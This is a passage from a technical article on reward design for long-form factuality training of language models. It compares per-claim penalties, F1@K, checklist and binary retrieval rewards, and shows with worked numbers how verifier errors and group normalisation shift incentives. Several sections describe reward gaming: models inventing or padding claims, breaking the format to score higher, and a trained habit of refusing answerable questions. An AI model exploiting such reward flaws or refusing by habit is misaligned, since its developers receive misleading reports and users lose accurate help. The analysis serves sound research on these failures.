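| Relevance, verifiability and faithfulness | 78.1 | 83.7 | 49.2 |
| Calibration | 82.5 | 89.8 | 64.7 |
| Priced reward | 84.4 | 90.2 | 65.9 |

Calibration produced most of the improvement, probably because discarding claims with confidence below 0.8 works better when the confidences are accurate. The reward with a per-claim penalty improved results by 1.9 points on FactBench, 0.4 on LongFact and 1.2 on biographies.

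Liu and Wang compare their final model with Chen and colleagues' model, which scored 77.1, 79.4 and 47.1 on the same three tests. The large gap on biographies is hard to interpret because Liu and Wang took those scores from the earlier paper, where the untrained Llama scored 25.9% on biographies, compared with 45.7% in their own. Training added 21.2 points in Chen and colleagues' paper and 20.2 in Liu and Wang's, so much of the difference between the two trained models may come from how the two groups ran the test.

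The researchers also tried to train accuracy and calibration with one reward, by adding 1 − (verdict − confidence)² for each claim. About 95% of the model's confidences then rose above 0.9. Liu and Wang explain that correct claims came to dominate training, and that differences in content between responses outweighed differences in calibration. The combined formula also weakens the per-claim deduction. For a claim stated with full confidence, the expected reward is 2q − 0.6, which cuts the break-even probability from 0.6 to 0.3. A false claim listed with zero confidence earns 0.4, so the model can gain reward even from claims it knows are wrong.

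### How verifier errors change the price

Liu and Wang treat each verdict as the truth about its claim. With verifier errors, the expected reward becomes

a × T + J × true S − ε × T = J × (true S − T × (ε − a)/J)

The model therefore behaves as if the verifier were perfect and the penalty per claim were (ε − a)/J. For the example verifier, a penalty of 0.5 acts like a penalty of 0.45/0.75, or 0.6. A claim with a 55% chance of being true therefore lowers the expected reward, when it should raise it slightly.

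| Response | Claims (T) | True S | True total at ε = 0.5 | Expected observed total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| B | 20 | 16 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| C | 40 | 26 | 6.0 | 1.5 |

With perfect verdicts, B and C tie, because half of C's 20 additional claims are true, which is just enough to offset the per-claim penalty. With the verifier's errors, C ties with A instead. C's advantage (its reward minus the group mean) falls from +1.17 to −0.50, so training discourages a response that the developer meant to encourage. Precision doesn't have this problem if errors are equally likely for every claim.

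The effective price can also fall below ε. This happens when a/(a + b) is greater than ε, meaning that false acceptances make up a large enough share of the verifier's two error rates combined. Gupta and Joshi report that verifiers based on language models tend to accept too much. They cite one that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of right ones. If a claim verifier had those error rates, a price of 0.5 would act like a price of 0.33.

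The next table gives the effective price for several verifiers. The VeriScore rates are the earlier estimates from the audit by Amatya and colleagues.

| Source of the error rates | a | b | Effective price at ε = 0.5 | At ε = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example verifier | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| VeriScore audit, biographies | 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| VeriScore audit, Alpaca-Fact | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
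| Human check in *VeriFastScore* | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Mathematics verifier | 0.336 | 0.162 | 0.33 | 0.53 |

At Liu and Wang's charge of 0.6 per claim, the break-even probability could thus be anywhere from 0.53 to 0.88. It can also vary within one response. If the false-refute rates are 5% for general statements and 35% for obscure details, as in the earlier example, and the false-support rate is 5% for both, the break-even probability is 0.61 for the general statements and 0.92 for the details.

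Liu and Wang chose the penalty for each claim by experiment. They trained models with penalties from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2 and found that 0.6 gave the best trade-off between accuracy and recall. At a penalty of 1, where even a supported claim adds nothing to the reward, the model became too cautious and its recall fell. These runs included any errors the verifier made, so 0.6 suits that verifier and those prompts, and another verifier may need a different penalty. Liu and Wang also compared the penalties on the benchmarks they used for their main results, which may make 0.6 look better than it is.

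A developer who has measured a and b can calculate the charge instead. To make the model behave as if the charge per claim were ε, the developer sets it to a + J × ε. For the example verifier and an intended charge of 0.5, this is 0.425. The expected totals for A, B and C are then 1.875, 4.5 and 4.5, exactly three quarters of the true totals. This adapts the correction that El Mansouri and colleagues applied to pass/fail grading. Subtracting a no longer cancels in the advantage, because it is now subtracted once per claim and longer responses lose more.

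The correction works only while the error rates stay the same. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that had no reference answers and rejected 68% of wrong responses from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one, so its false-support rate rose from 0.32 to 0.83. If a claim verifier's false-support rate, a, rose that much during training, it would exceed a penalty of 0.6 per claim, and invented claims would earn reward on average.

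### Prompts on which most claims lose reward

On a hard prompt, the average claim's chance of passing the fact check may be lower than the deduction for each claim. With a deduction of 0.6, a response with 20 claims, 9 of them supported, scores 9 − 12 = −3, which is lower than the −1 for a response that breaks the format. Any 20-claim response with fewer than 11 supported claims also scores below −1, so on such prompts malformed answers can earn a higher reward than honest attempts. A larger penalty for breaking the format would remove this incentive.

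A single safe claim can lower the reward by at most 0.6, so the model can also limit its losses by saying very little. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, show how far this can go with short questions. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to choose between answering and refusing, penalizing wrong answers and using a mix of questions on which answering everything would lose reward. On 500 questions the model could answer well, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When forced to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time.

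Training on the hard questions had given the model a general habit of refusing. When Che and colleagues removed the reward signal from only those questions, the median stayed at 1.000. A larger model collapsed too, and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps. A penalty per claim may do less damage when a model writes a biography, because it can drop doubtful claims one at a time instead of refusing outright.

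Che and colleagues recommend having the model answer every question and report its confidence during training, and discarding low-confidence answers only when people use it. Liu and Wang follow part of this advice by filtering claims at a threshold of 0.8 when the model is in use, but they also subtract a penalty from the reward for each claim during training.

### Long responses and the spread of the group

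The total charge, ε × T, is fixed once the claims are known, so subtracting it from the plain count leaves the noise unchanged. In a group made up of responses A, B and C, if verdict errors are independent, C contributes 58% of the total noise variance and A contributes 10%. If each pair of verdicts within a response has a correlation of 0.1, C's share rises to 72%.

Subtracting a penalty for each claim removes much of the score difference between short and long responses, but not the noise from verdict errors. Under the plain count, these errors almost never reverse the ranking of B and C. With a penalty of 0.5 per claim, B leads C by 1.5 on average, but C scores higher about 29% of the time, by the normal approximation.

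Under GRPO, noise in a long response also changes the advantages of every other response in its group. Suppose eight responses each make 20 claims, and the verifier supports 11, 12, 13, 13, 13, 13, 14 and 15 of them. If each supported claim adds 1 and every claim made subtracts 0.5, the totals run from 1 to 5 with a standard deviation of 1.12, so the advantages of the best and worst responses differ by 3.6.

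Suppose a response with 60 claims, half of them true, replaces one of the responses with 13 supported claims. If the verifier marks 25 of the 60 as supported, the new response's total is −5 and the group's standard deviation rises to 2.87. The advantages of the best and worst 20-claim responses are then only 1.4 apart, and the advantage of the response with 12 supported claims rises from −0.89 to zero. If the verifier had marked 30 as supported, the gap would have been 2.7. Random verifier errors on one long response can therefore nearly halve how strongly training distinguishes the others.

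Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*, prove that as one reward in a group of G becomes more extreme, its advantage approaches √(G − 1) in size, about 2.65 for a group of eight, while the differences among the others shrink towards zero. They tested this on saved rewards for groups of 16 responses, shifting one reward at a time by up to 16 standard deviations. In one comparison, the differences among the other responses fell to 3.5% of their original size, but limiting how much any one reward could count kept them at 52%. A real claim total cannot be arbitrarily extreme, because the number of claims limits it.

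Dr. GRPO skips this division, so the best and worst 20-claim responses stay 4 apart regardless of the long response's score. But when the long response's total is −5, its advantage is −7, and any error in that total enters the update at nearly full size. Li and colleagues show that a simple shared scale cannot both limit the outlier's influence and preserve the differences among the other responses.

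When the responses score almost alike, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the small differences between them. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes a recommendation system whose reward is the share of people who named an item. If only one list in a group matches an item, it gets the same advantage whether one person out of 40 named that item or all 40 did. In a group of eight responses, if seven have equal totals and the eighth has one more supported verdict, the eighth gets the maximum advantage of 2.65.

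Dividing by the group's standard deviation can even cancel the deduction for each claim. Suppose seven responses make no claims and score 0, and the eighth makes one claim. With a deduction of 0.6, the eighth response scores 0.4 if the claim is supported and −0.6 if not, but GRPO turns these scores into advantages of +2.65 and −2.65. Making the claim then has a positive expected advantage whenever its chance of support exceeds 0.5, instead of the 0.6 required without the division. Che and colleagues derive this result for short answers and find that it holds for any penalty once answers become rare.

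### Kang and colleagues' linear reward

A price of 0.6 had already appeared, in a different form, in the work of Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. Their reward gave 2 points for every correct fact and took away 3 for every incorrect one. For S correct facts out of T this is

2S − 3(T − S) = 5 × (S − 0.6T)

which is five times the reward that Liu and Wang used.

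Kang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B to write one-sentence biographies and plot summaries. FActScore was too slow and expensive to score every response during training, so they used it to label 10,000 examples for each task and trained a reward model on them. The reward model split a response into facts and used what it had learned in training to predict whether each was correct.

They expected predictions that were too high to do more harm than predictions that were too low. If the reward model accepts an invented fact, the model being trained learns to invent more, whereas rejecting a true fact mainly teaches it to leave things out. A verifier with a = 0.30 and b = 0.05 turns a price of 0.6 into an effective price of 0.46, while one with the two rates swapped turns it into 0.85, even though J is 0.65 for both.

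To avoid overly high predictions, Kang and colleagues built what they call a conservative reward model. They trained it on responses written by Llama 2 7B, the model it was built from. Llama's responses on subjects it knew little about were mostly wrong, so the reward model learned to give low scores to responses on unfamiliar subjects. A standard reward model was trained on GPT-3.5's responses. These included correct facts that Llama could not recognize, so the standard model learned to score unfamiliar claims as if they were probably correct.

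| Training | True facts, biographies | True facts, plots |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 47% | 45% |
| Standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| Conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

The two reward models produced about the same number of true facts per response, but the conservative one produced far fewer false facts. For the film *The Whales of August*, the supervised model invented a town in Maine, while the model trained with the conservative reward wrote only that two elderly sisters live together in Maine.

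Kang and colleagues attribute the improvement to avoiding overestimates. But Llama 2 7B generated both the text their conservative reward model was trained on and the text it later scored, so the reward model may just have been more accurate on that text. Separating the two explanations would require comparing reward models whose errors are equally large but in opposite directions.

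## F1@K and the target number of facts

With F1@K, the developer chooses K, the number of facts a good answer should contain, rather than setting a deduction per claim that determines how likely a claim must be to be true before it is worth making. The score comes from the SAFE checker. Song and colleagues used it to compare finished answers, and *FACTALIGN* (Huang and Chen, 2024) used it to train models.

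### From a harmonic mean to one fraction

Written out, the harmonic mean of precision, S/T, and recall, S/K capped at 1, is

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A response with no supported claims scores 0. The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two inputs, so a response can't score high with one safe fact or a long list of mostly false claims.

While S is at most K, putting S/T and S/K into the formula and cancelling gives

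F1@K = 2S/(T + K)

Above K, recall stays at 1 and the score is

F1@K = 2S/(S + T)

which depends only on precision.

The recall formula printed in the FactAlign paper divides the total number of claims by K, instead of the number of supported claims, S. The paper's results fit S/K better, and Amatya and colleagues also use that definition. For example, one untrained model averaged 66.8 claims at 77.4% precision with K = 100, and its reported score is 0.617. S/K gives about 0.62, while the printed formula gives about 0.72. The difference would matter in training because a false claim raises recall as much as a true one under the printed formula. Response B, with 16 true claims out of 20, could then raise its score by inventing a fact.

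When the number of supported claims, S, is below the target K, F1@K and the smoothed precision of Chen and colleagues both have the form S/(T + c), apart from a factor of 2, where T is the total number of claims. Plain precision has c = 0, smoothed precision has c = 1 and F1@K has c = K. As c grows, differences in T matter less, so raising K moves the ranking of responses away from precision and towards a plain count of supported claims.

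### When another claim pays

Suppose a response is below the target and the model adds a claim with probability q of a supported verdict. The expected score changes by

(2q − current F1@K)/(T + K + 1)

so the break-even probability is half the current score. Since F1@K can't exceed 1, this is never more than 0.5, and it can pay to add claims that are probably false. With K = 20 and perfect verdicts, B scores 0.80 and breaks even at 0.40. If the model adds eight claims to B and four are true, the score rises to 0.83 while precision falls from 0.80 to 0.71.

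*Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) derives the same rule for classifiers. If the probabilities are calibrated, the threshold that maximizes F1 is half the best achievable F1. *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) derives this by writing F1 as twice the true positives divided by the sum of predicted and actual positives. For a factuality reward, the true positives are the supported claims, and the predicted positives are all the claims made. The developer picks K to replace the number of actual positives, which a dataset would otherwise fix.

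Lipton and colleagues also showed that a classifier with no information gets its best F1 by labelling everything positive. Similarly, a model that can't distinguish its true claims from its false ones should keep adding claims until K of them are true. If each claim has a 30% chance of being true and K is 20, a response with 20 claims scores about 0.30, while one with 67 claims, 20 true and 47 false, scores 0.46.

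Above the target, recall can't rise any further. The exact break-even probability is then

S/(T + 1) × (1 + 2/(S + T))

which is very close to current precision. For C, with 26 true claims out of 40, both are 0.65. The threshold therefore jumps when S reaches K. For a response with 80% precision, it goes from 0.44 to 0.80, and claims that were worth adding just before the target become worth cutting just after it.

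The next table gives each response's break-even probability, expressed as the claim's chance of being true. The calculation uses the example verifier and the expected number of supported claims.

| Response | Smoothed precision | F1@20 | F1@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (5 claims, 5 true) | 0.82 | 0.15 | below 0 |
| B (20 claims, 16 true) | 0.76 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| C (40 claims, 26 true) | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.14 |

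With K = 100, adding a claim that is certainly false still raises A's expected score, because the verifier accepts 5% of false claims and the added claim needs only a 3.8% chance of acceptance. C's figure of 0.66 falls to about 0.6 after accounting for the chance that verifier errors leave C with fewer than 20 supported claims.

### Verdict noise and the target

When S is below the target K, the noise in F1@K is the noise in S multiplied by 2/(T + K). If verdict errors are independent and precision is fixed, the noise in F1@K is proportional to √T/(T + K), which is greatest at T = K and falls slowly on either side. A response with half or twice as many claims as the target has 94% of the maximum noise, and one with a quarter or four times as many has 80%, provided S is still below K.

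For A, the noise with K = 20 is 0.07, compared with 0.18 under plain precision, because the constant in the denominator makes each verdict count for less. For B, the noise is 0.08 under both, since precision and F1@K are equal when T = K. Above the target, the noise falls with length, as it does for precision. If verdict errors within a response are correlated, the noise keeps rising with length until the response reaches the target, and there is no peak at T = K.

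Verifier errors also shift the average scores by different amounts.

| Response | True S | True F1@20 | Expected observed S | F1@20 at that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.40 | 4.0 | 0.32 |
| B | 16 | 0.80 | 13.0 | 0.65 |
| C | 26 | 0.79 | 21.5 | 0.70 |

B scores slightly higher than C with perfect verdicts, but C scores 0.05 higher with the example verifier. C has six more true claims than the target requires, so the verifier can reject several of them and lower only C's precision, not its recall. B has no extra true claims, so false rejections lower both. A model can therefore reduce the effect of false rejections on its score by making more claims than the target requires.

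Averaged over individual verdict errors, C scores about 0.69 and beats B in roughly two thirds of comparisons. Sampling more responses wouldn't help, because the errors favour C on average. A developer who knows a and b could instead estimate true S as (observed S − a × T)/J and then apply the formula. The estimates of S average 16 for B and 26 for C, which puts B back ahead of C.

### Labels from a cut-off

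Huang and Chen used F1@K to label responses for training, rather than directly as a reward. They trained with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which requires only a label of desirable or undesirable for each response. They labeled a response desirable if its F1@100 was above 0.75, which split their training responses roughly in half. Amatya and colleagues describe the cut-off as the model's own mean.

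A second loss, with twice the weight, applied KTO to each sentence. A sentence counted as desirable only if the checker marked every claim in it as supported. With the example verifier, a sentence containing three true claims would fail this test almost half the time.

The checker used GPT-3.5 to extract claims and judge them against passages from a 2021 copy of Wikipedia. For each of 38 topics, GPT-4 Turbo wrote 30 questions about specific objects, such as people, places or companies. Huang and Chen ran three rounds of training, each with new questions and fresh responses from the current model, and mixed in general preference data to keep the model helpful.

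A few wrong verdicts don't change the label of a response that scores far from the 0.75 cut-off, but close to it, a single wrong verdict can make training discourage a response it should encourage. For a response with 100 claims near the cut-off, the example verifier's independent errors produce noise of about 0.04 in F1@100. A response whose expected score is 0.03 above the cut-off then gets the wrong label about 22% of the time. If verdicts have a correlation of 0.1, the noise rises to about 0.13, and even a response 0.10 above the cut-off is mislabelled about 22% of the time. Putting the cut-off near the middle of the scores probably makes close cases common.

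A fixed cut-off is also affected by errors that GRPO would cancel. If 88 of a response's 100 claims are true, its true F1@100 is 0.88, but the example verifier would give it about 0.71 and an undesirable label. A cut-off at the mean observed score would fall along with the scores, so errors that affect all prompts equally would matter less. But neither cut-off is set separately for each prompt, so if the search finds little about a subject, most responses about it may be labelled undesirable, including the best ones.

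Huang and Chen tried three cut-offs, each for one round of training. F1@100 was 74.3 with a cut-off of 0.65, 77.1 with 0.75 and 73.7 with 0.85. They suggest that 0.75 did best because it balanced the two labels.

### The published gains

The results below are from LongFact, with a request for as many details and examples as possible added to each prompt.

| Model | Claims per response | Precision | F1@100 |
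|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 66.8 → 135.1 | 77.4% → 79.6% | 61.7 → 86.5 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 81.5 → 106.7 | 74.4% → 78.3% | 66.9 → 82.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 121.5 → 132.6 | 71.9% → 78.5% | 80.0 → 87.3 |

Gemma's gain of 24.8 points came almost entirely from making more claims. It would have scored only about 64 with its new precision but its old number of claims. Its unsupported claims per response also rose, from about 15 to 28. Llama started much closer to the target, with about 87 supported claims, and improved mostly through higher precision. Its unsupported claims fell from about 34 to 29.

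The break-even rule predicts this pattern, but F1@100 may not be the only cause. Huang and Chen note that alignment methods in general tend to produce longer answers, probably because both people and language models prefer them. After one round of training, Gemma scored 77.1 with all the data and 68.9 with only the general preference data, so the general data alone accounted for almost half of that round's gain.

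The sentence-level loss also contributed. Removing it lowered F1@100 after one round from 77.1 to 73.1 and precision from 78.4% to 73.3%. In a separate experiment, Huang and Chen labelled some responses by precision and others by recall. Changing the mix shifted the trained model between high precision and high recall, so a developer can also set this trade-off through the labels.

### A checkpoint that improved and a model that got worse

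Amatya and colleagues tested the released FactAlign model, which is based on Llama 3 8B, and one they trained themselves. On 190 LongFact prompts, the released model scored 2.68 points higher than its base model in F1@100, with a 95% interval of 1.28 to 4.15. The fairest comparison is with the published gain of 7.3 points for Llama, not the 24.8 points for Gemma.

Supported claims per response rose from 30.5 to 32.4 and unsupported claims fell from 14.7 to 12.0, so the released model became more accurate without writing more claims. Both models were far below the target of 100. Amatya and colleagues used a newer version of LongFact, which changed the same model's absolute score by about 19 points, so only differences within their evaluation are meaningful. They also had to score both models in the same session, because scoring one model twice on 64 prompts gave results 1.5 points apart, more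 than half the gain they were trying to measure.

The reproduction trained Gemma 2B for three rounds but left out the general preference data. F1@100 fell by 2.64 points, from 0.428 to 0.401 (95% interval for the drop: 0.90 to 4.49). In the original paper, leaving out this data also removed the gain, and the score went from 61.7 before training to 61.3 after one round. The reproduction therefore supports that ablation but doesn't test the complete method.

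The retrained model wrote shorter answers, averaging 593 words instead of 705, but made more claims per hundred words, 10.0 instead of 7.7. Unsupported claims grew faster than supported ones. Responses contained between 1 and 253 claims, and F1@100 is low at both extremes because very short answers have little recall and, in very long ones, supported claims beyond the hundredth don't raise the score. Huang and Chen found that models trained without the general data often repeated themselves. In the reproduction, however, the share of responses that repeated a sentence at least three times fell from 33% to 19%, so repetition doesn't explain the lower score.

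### Choosing K

The choice of K can decide which response training favours. The table gives the true F1@K for the three example responses.

| K | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.37 |

Song and colleagues set K separately for each kind of prompt, as the median number of claims across all the responses they were comparing, so K depends on which models are in the comparison. Amatya and colleagues computed K for several pools of models. For biographies, it was 29 when they used a single model and 5 when the pool included five versions of FAITH, the model that answered in a few words. The untrained model's F1@K on the same biographies was 0.331 with K = 29 and 0.442 with K = 5. The ranking of the methods changed little, but the shift in scores was larger than most differences between methods.

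A median also gives the same K to a question that needs five facts and one that needs fifty. Song and colleagues warn that F1@K penalizes short, direct answers when other models add background information. For example, the newer of two GPT-3.5 versions averaged 8.6 sentences per response and scored 43.5, while the older one averaged 16.0 sentences and scored 56.0. Song and colleagues attribute the newer version's lower score to reduced recall.

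Chen and colleagues rejected this kind of recall for their evaluation, calling K a "semi-arbitrary constant" that doesn't reflect how many claims an answer should contain. They reported the number of supported claims instead. That works for a table of results, where readers can weigh precision and detail themselves, but a reward has to combine the two. Their reward requires choosing a weight for the log bonus instead of choosing K.

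### A checklist instead of a number

In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (KLCF), Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced the target number with a list of facts for each prompt. They sampled eight answers from the base model, extracted the claims and checked them against Wikipedia. They then removed duplicates and unimportant items from the supported claims. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, this reduced the list from an average of 38 claims per prompt to 11.

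During training, another model compares each answer with the checklist and marks every item as consistent, contradictory or missing. Recall is the share of all checklist items marked consistent. Checklist precision is the share marked consistent after leaving out the missing items. A third term, truthfulness, covers everything else in the answer. It is the average score that a separate model gives the answer's claims. That model learned from the base model's own claims, labelled as supported or refuted. In the best version, recall and checklist precision each have a weight of 1/4, and truthfulness has 1/2.

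Repeating a fact, splitting it into several claims, or adding true facts about another subject doesn't raise checklist recall. For an obscure person the checklist will probably be short, so full recall doesn't require twenty facts that the model hasn't learned. Safe filler can still raise the truthfulness average, just as it raises precision.

This reward is also stricter about doubtful claims than F1@K. Suppose an answer makes 20 claims with an average truthfulness score of 0.9 and has correctly covered 8 of 11 checklist items. If the truthfulness model's score for each claim equals the claim's real chance of being correct, attempting a ninth item raises the combined value of the three terms only if that chance is above about 0.66. Under F1@K, the threshold is never more than 0.5 while the answer is below the target number of facts.

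Li and colleagues trained the Qwen model with GRPO and varied the weights. The table shows recall, precision and F1 on LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia, with K = 32. The win rate is how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's LongFact answers to the base model's.

| Reward | Recall@32 | Precision | F1@32 | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.661 | 0.435 | 0.511 | – |
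| Checklist only | 0.678 | 0.424 | 0.508 | 95.0% |
| Checklist and truthfulness | 0.681 | 0.552 | 0.568 | 94.6% |
| Truthfulness only | 0.369 | 0.724 | 0.422 | 36.8% |

The checklist reward alone did not improve precision, because it doesn't penalize false claims about facts outside the list. The truthfulness reward alone cut recall nearly in half. Combining the two raised precision by 12 points and recall slightly. On LongFact, the combined reward raised F1@64 from 0.637 to 0.733, mostly by improving recall.

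The full reward also included a general quality score and a length penalty. The penalty started at 850 tokens and reached −1 at 2,048. Responses settled at around 700 tokens, so some of the restraint may come from the length penalty rather than the checklist.

The most useful comparison for measuring what the checklist adds is with a reward that combined FActScore with the number of claims. Li and colleagues trained both versions from a Qwen model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. KLCF scored higher on LongWiki (0.651 against 0.610) and slightly higher on LongFact (0.692 against 0.685), but slightly lower on the harder Factory questions (0.242 against 0.247). Its win rates were 9 points higher on LongFact and 5 points higher on Factory. The checklist seems to have improved what the answers covered more than F1@K.

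The checklist also makes training faster. After about 20 hours of preparation, computing the rewards took 127 seconds per training step, compared with 1,056 for FActScore. But the list contains only facts that the base model mentioned in eight attempts and that Wikipedia supported, so a correct fact outside it doesn't count toward recall. The model that compares answers with the checklist was also only 90% accurate on a small English test set and 88% on a Chinese one.

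## One error and the response scores zero

Under precision, counting and F1@K, adding true claims can offset a false one. All-or-nothing scoring prevents this by giving a response 1 if every claim passes the check and 0 if any fails. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026), which trains models on instructions with several requirements, compares this rule with scoring by the share of requirements met. A weak model rarely meets every requirement, so all-or-nothing scoring gives it little to learn from. Scoring by share gives more frequent feedback, but two responses that fail completely different requirements can get the same score.

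The main factuality experiment with an all-or-nothing rule is *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, by Chen, Asai and colleagues (a different group from Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, who combined precision with a log bonus and a judge). Its Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward (Binary RAR) does not combine separate claim verdicts, and the arithmetic of combining them shows the problem this avoids.

### Multiplying the verdicts

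If verdict errors are independent, the chance that a response passes is the product of the chances for its claims:

pass probability = (1 − b)^(true S) × a^(T − true S)

For a response with no false claims this is (1 − b)^T. The table gives its value for three false-refute rates: the example verifier's, the one implied by the human check in *VeriFastScore*, and a lower one.

| False-refute rate (b) | 5 claims | 20 claims | 40 claims |
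|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 33% | 1.2% | 0.01% |
| 0.04 | 82% | 44% | 20% |
| 0.02 | 90% | 67% | 45% |

When the reward is precision, the verifier's errors partly average out as a response gets longer, but when every claim must pass, they compound. With the example verifier, a correct 20-claim response earns the reward about once in 87 attempts. A five-claim response with one false claim earns it about once in 50, so the short response with an error is more likely to be rewarded than the long, correct one.

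The model's own mistakes also penalize longer responses. If each claim has a 95% chance of being true, five claims are all true 77% of the time and twenty are all true 36% of the time. With the example verifier's errors included, the chance of avoiding a zero is 26% for five claims and 0.4% for twenty.

Adding a claim with probability q of passing multiplies the response's chance of passing by q. The break-even probability is therefore 1, and no additional claim can raise the expected reward. With the example verifier, adding even a claim that is certainly true cuts the expected reward by a fifth. The model in the four-fact example would state only the fact most likely to be correct, as it would under plain precision.

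The same property means that padding never raises a response's score. Twenty safe general statements raised response B's expected score to match A's under precision, but they would not help B under all-or-nothing scoring because its four false claims would remain. A model can still gain by replacing a doubtful detail with a vaguer claim, which is more likely to pass.

Correlated errors, which made precision noisier, raise the pass rate here. Suppose again that the false-refute rate is 0.05 for famous people and 0.35 for obscure ones. A correct 20-claim biography then passes 18% of the time on average, compared with 1.2% if the false-refute rate were 0.20 for everyone. But correct biographies of famous people pass 36% of the time, while those of obscure people pass only 0.02% of the time.

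*RLAC* (2025) avoids the compounding by checking a single claim. A second model, the critic, picks out one claim in a biography that it predicts is wrong, and FActScore checks only that claim against Wikipedia. A correct biography then passes with probability 1 − b, whatever its length. But the critic trains alongside the writer, so it may learn to pick true claims that Wikipedia leaves out, which would raise b.

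### Groups in which every response scores the same

If all the responses to a prompt score 0, or all score 1, every GRPO advantage is zero and the prompt teaches the model nothing about which answers are better. When each response passes with probability p and a group has G responses, the share of groups like this is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives. The same work shows that a prompt pushes the model hardest when half of its responses pass.

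Chen, Asai and colleagues sampled eight responses per prompt. With groups of that size, a pass probability of 33% leaves 4% of groups without a signal, and a pass probability of 1.2% leaves 91%. More than half the groups have no signal once the pass probability falls below about 8%. High pass probabilities also cause this problem, and at 95%, 66% of groups have no signal. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports a run with a binary reward in which 85% of groups had no signal at the worst point of training.

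Many developers add a KL penalty, which penalizes the model for moving away from the original model. *ExTra* (2026) proves that when all the scores in a group are equal, this penalty is the only part of the update left. These groups then pull the model back towards the original.

*SEVA* (2026), which trains a model to check facts, argues that a binary reward loses its signal on any task whose output has several required parts, if the model can't reliably get them all right at once. A biography with twenty claims is one such output. Based on similar failures, the practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends continuous rewards wherever possible, because a model that never scores 1 gets no signal about how to improve.

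*EP-GRPO* (2026) describes several ways to work around silent groups. Two of them are DAPO, which replaces these groups with newly sampled ones, and GRESO, which predicts which prompts will produce them and skips those prompts. Resampling takes extra computation and skipping saves some, but neither helps with a prompt the model almost never passes. A developer who filters this way would train mostly on subjects the model already knows fairly well.

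It isn't always bad for a group to provide no training signal. When eight responses are equally accurate, precision still ranks them by the verifier's random errors, and GRPO magnifies the differences. If all eight get the same binary score, the model doesn't learn from those errors.

### One reading of the whole response

Chen, Asai and colleagues took their training prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and kept those that called for verifiable facts. Before training, they ran a Google search for each prompt, saved up to ten web pages, and dropped any prompt with fewer than three reliable pages. During training, a keyword search picks eight 512-token passages from the saved pages. Qwen3-32B then reads the passages and the whole response together and returns a single score.

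That score is 0 only if the verifier finds a clear contradiction, such as a wrong date, name or cause. Omissions and statements that the passages neither support nor contradict don't count as errors, so a response no longer loses its reward for a true but obscure detail. However, this raises the false-support rate, because an invented detail also passes if the saved pages don't mention it.

In the human labels that Song and colleagues collected for VeriScore, 55% of claims were supported and only 2.8% were contradicted. As a rough estimate, if a response makes 20 claims at those rates and the labels are independent, the chance that all 20 are supported is less than 1 in 100,000, but the chance that none is contradicted is 57%. Only about 1% of groups of eight would then be silent. A small model writing about obscure people probably contradicts its sources more often, so its chance of having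 no contradicted claims would be lower than 57%.

Missing evidence does little harm under this design. If the saved pages are unrelated to the question, every response passes and the group provides no training signal. A mistake in the saved pages is more serious, because the same pages are used throughout training. A model that states the correct fact would lose the reward every time the verifier was given the mistaken passage, and would learn to leave the fact out.

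### Results on two Qwen3 models

Chen, Asai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B with Binary RAR and, for comparison, with a continuous VeriScore reward. The long-form hallucination rate is the share of claims that the checker did not mark as supported, averaged over biographies and questions about other real-world entities. The short-form rate is the share of wrong answers on two sets of short questions. AlpacaEval measures how often GPT-4.1 judges the model's answers better than a reference model's, after adjusting for length.

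| Model and reward | Long-form hallucination | Short-form hallucination | AlpacaEval | Average of ten general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 66.2% | 68.7% | 41.7 | 58.7 |
| VeriScore | 46.9% | 62.2% | 38.4 | 57.5 |
| Binary RAR | 37.7% | 41.9% | 43.0 | 58.2 |

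For the 8B model, the two rewards reduced long-form hallucination by similar amounts. Their 3-point difference comes almost entirely from biographies, where the hallucination rate was 45.8% with Binary RAR and 51.7% with VeriScore. On other entities, the rates were nearly equal, at 29.2% and 29.5%. The models differed more clearly in helpfulness. The VeriScore model lost 12.5 points on AlpacaEval, while the Binary RAR model lost less than one. For the 4B model, Binary RAR had the lower hallucination rate on both kinds of question, and the VeriScore model's loss on AlpacaEval was smaller.

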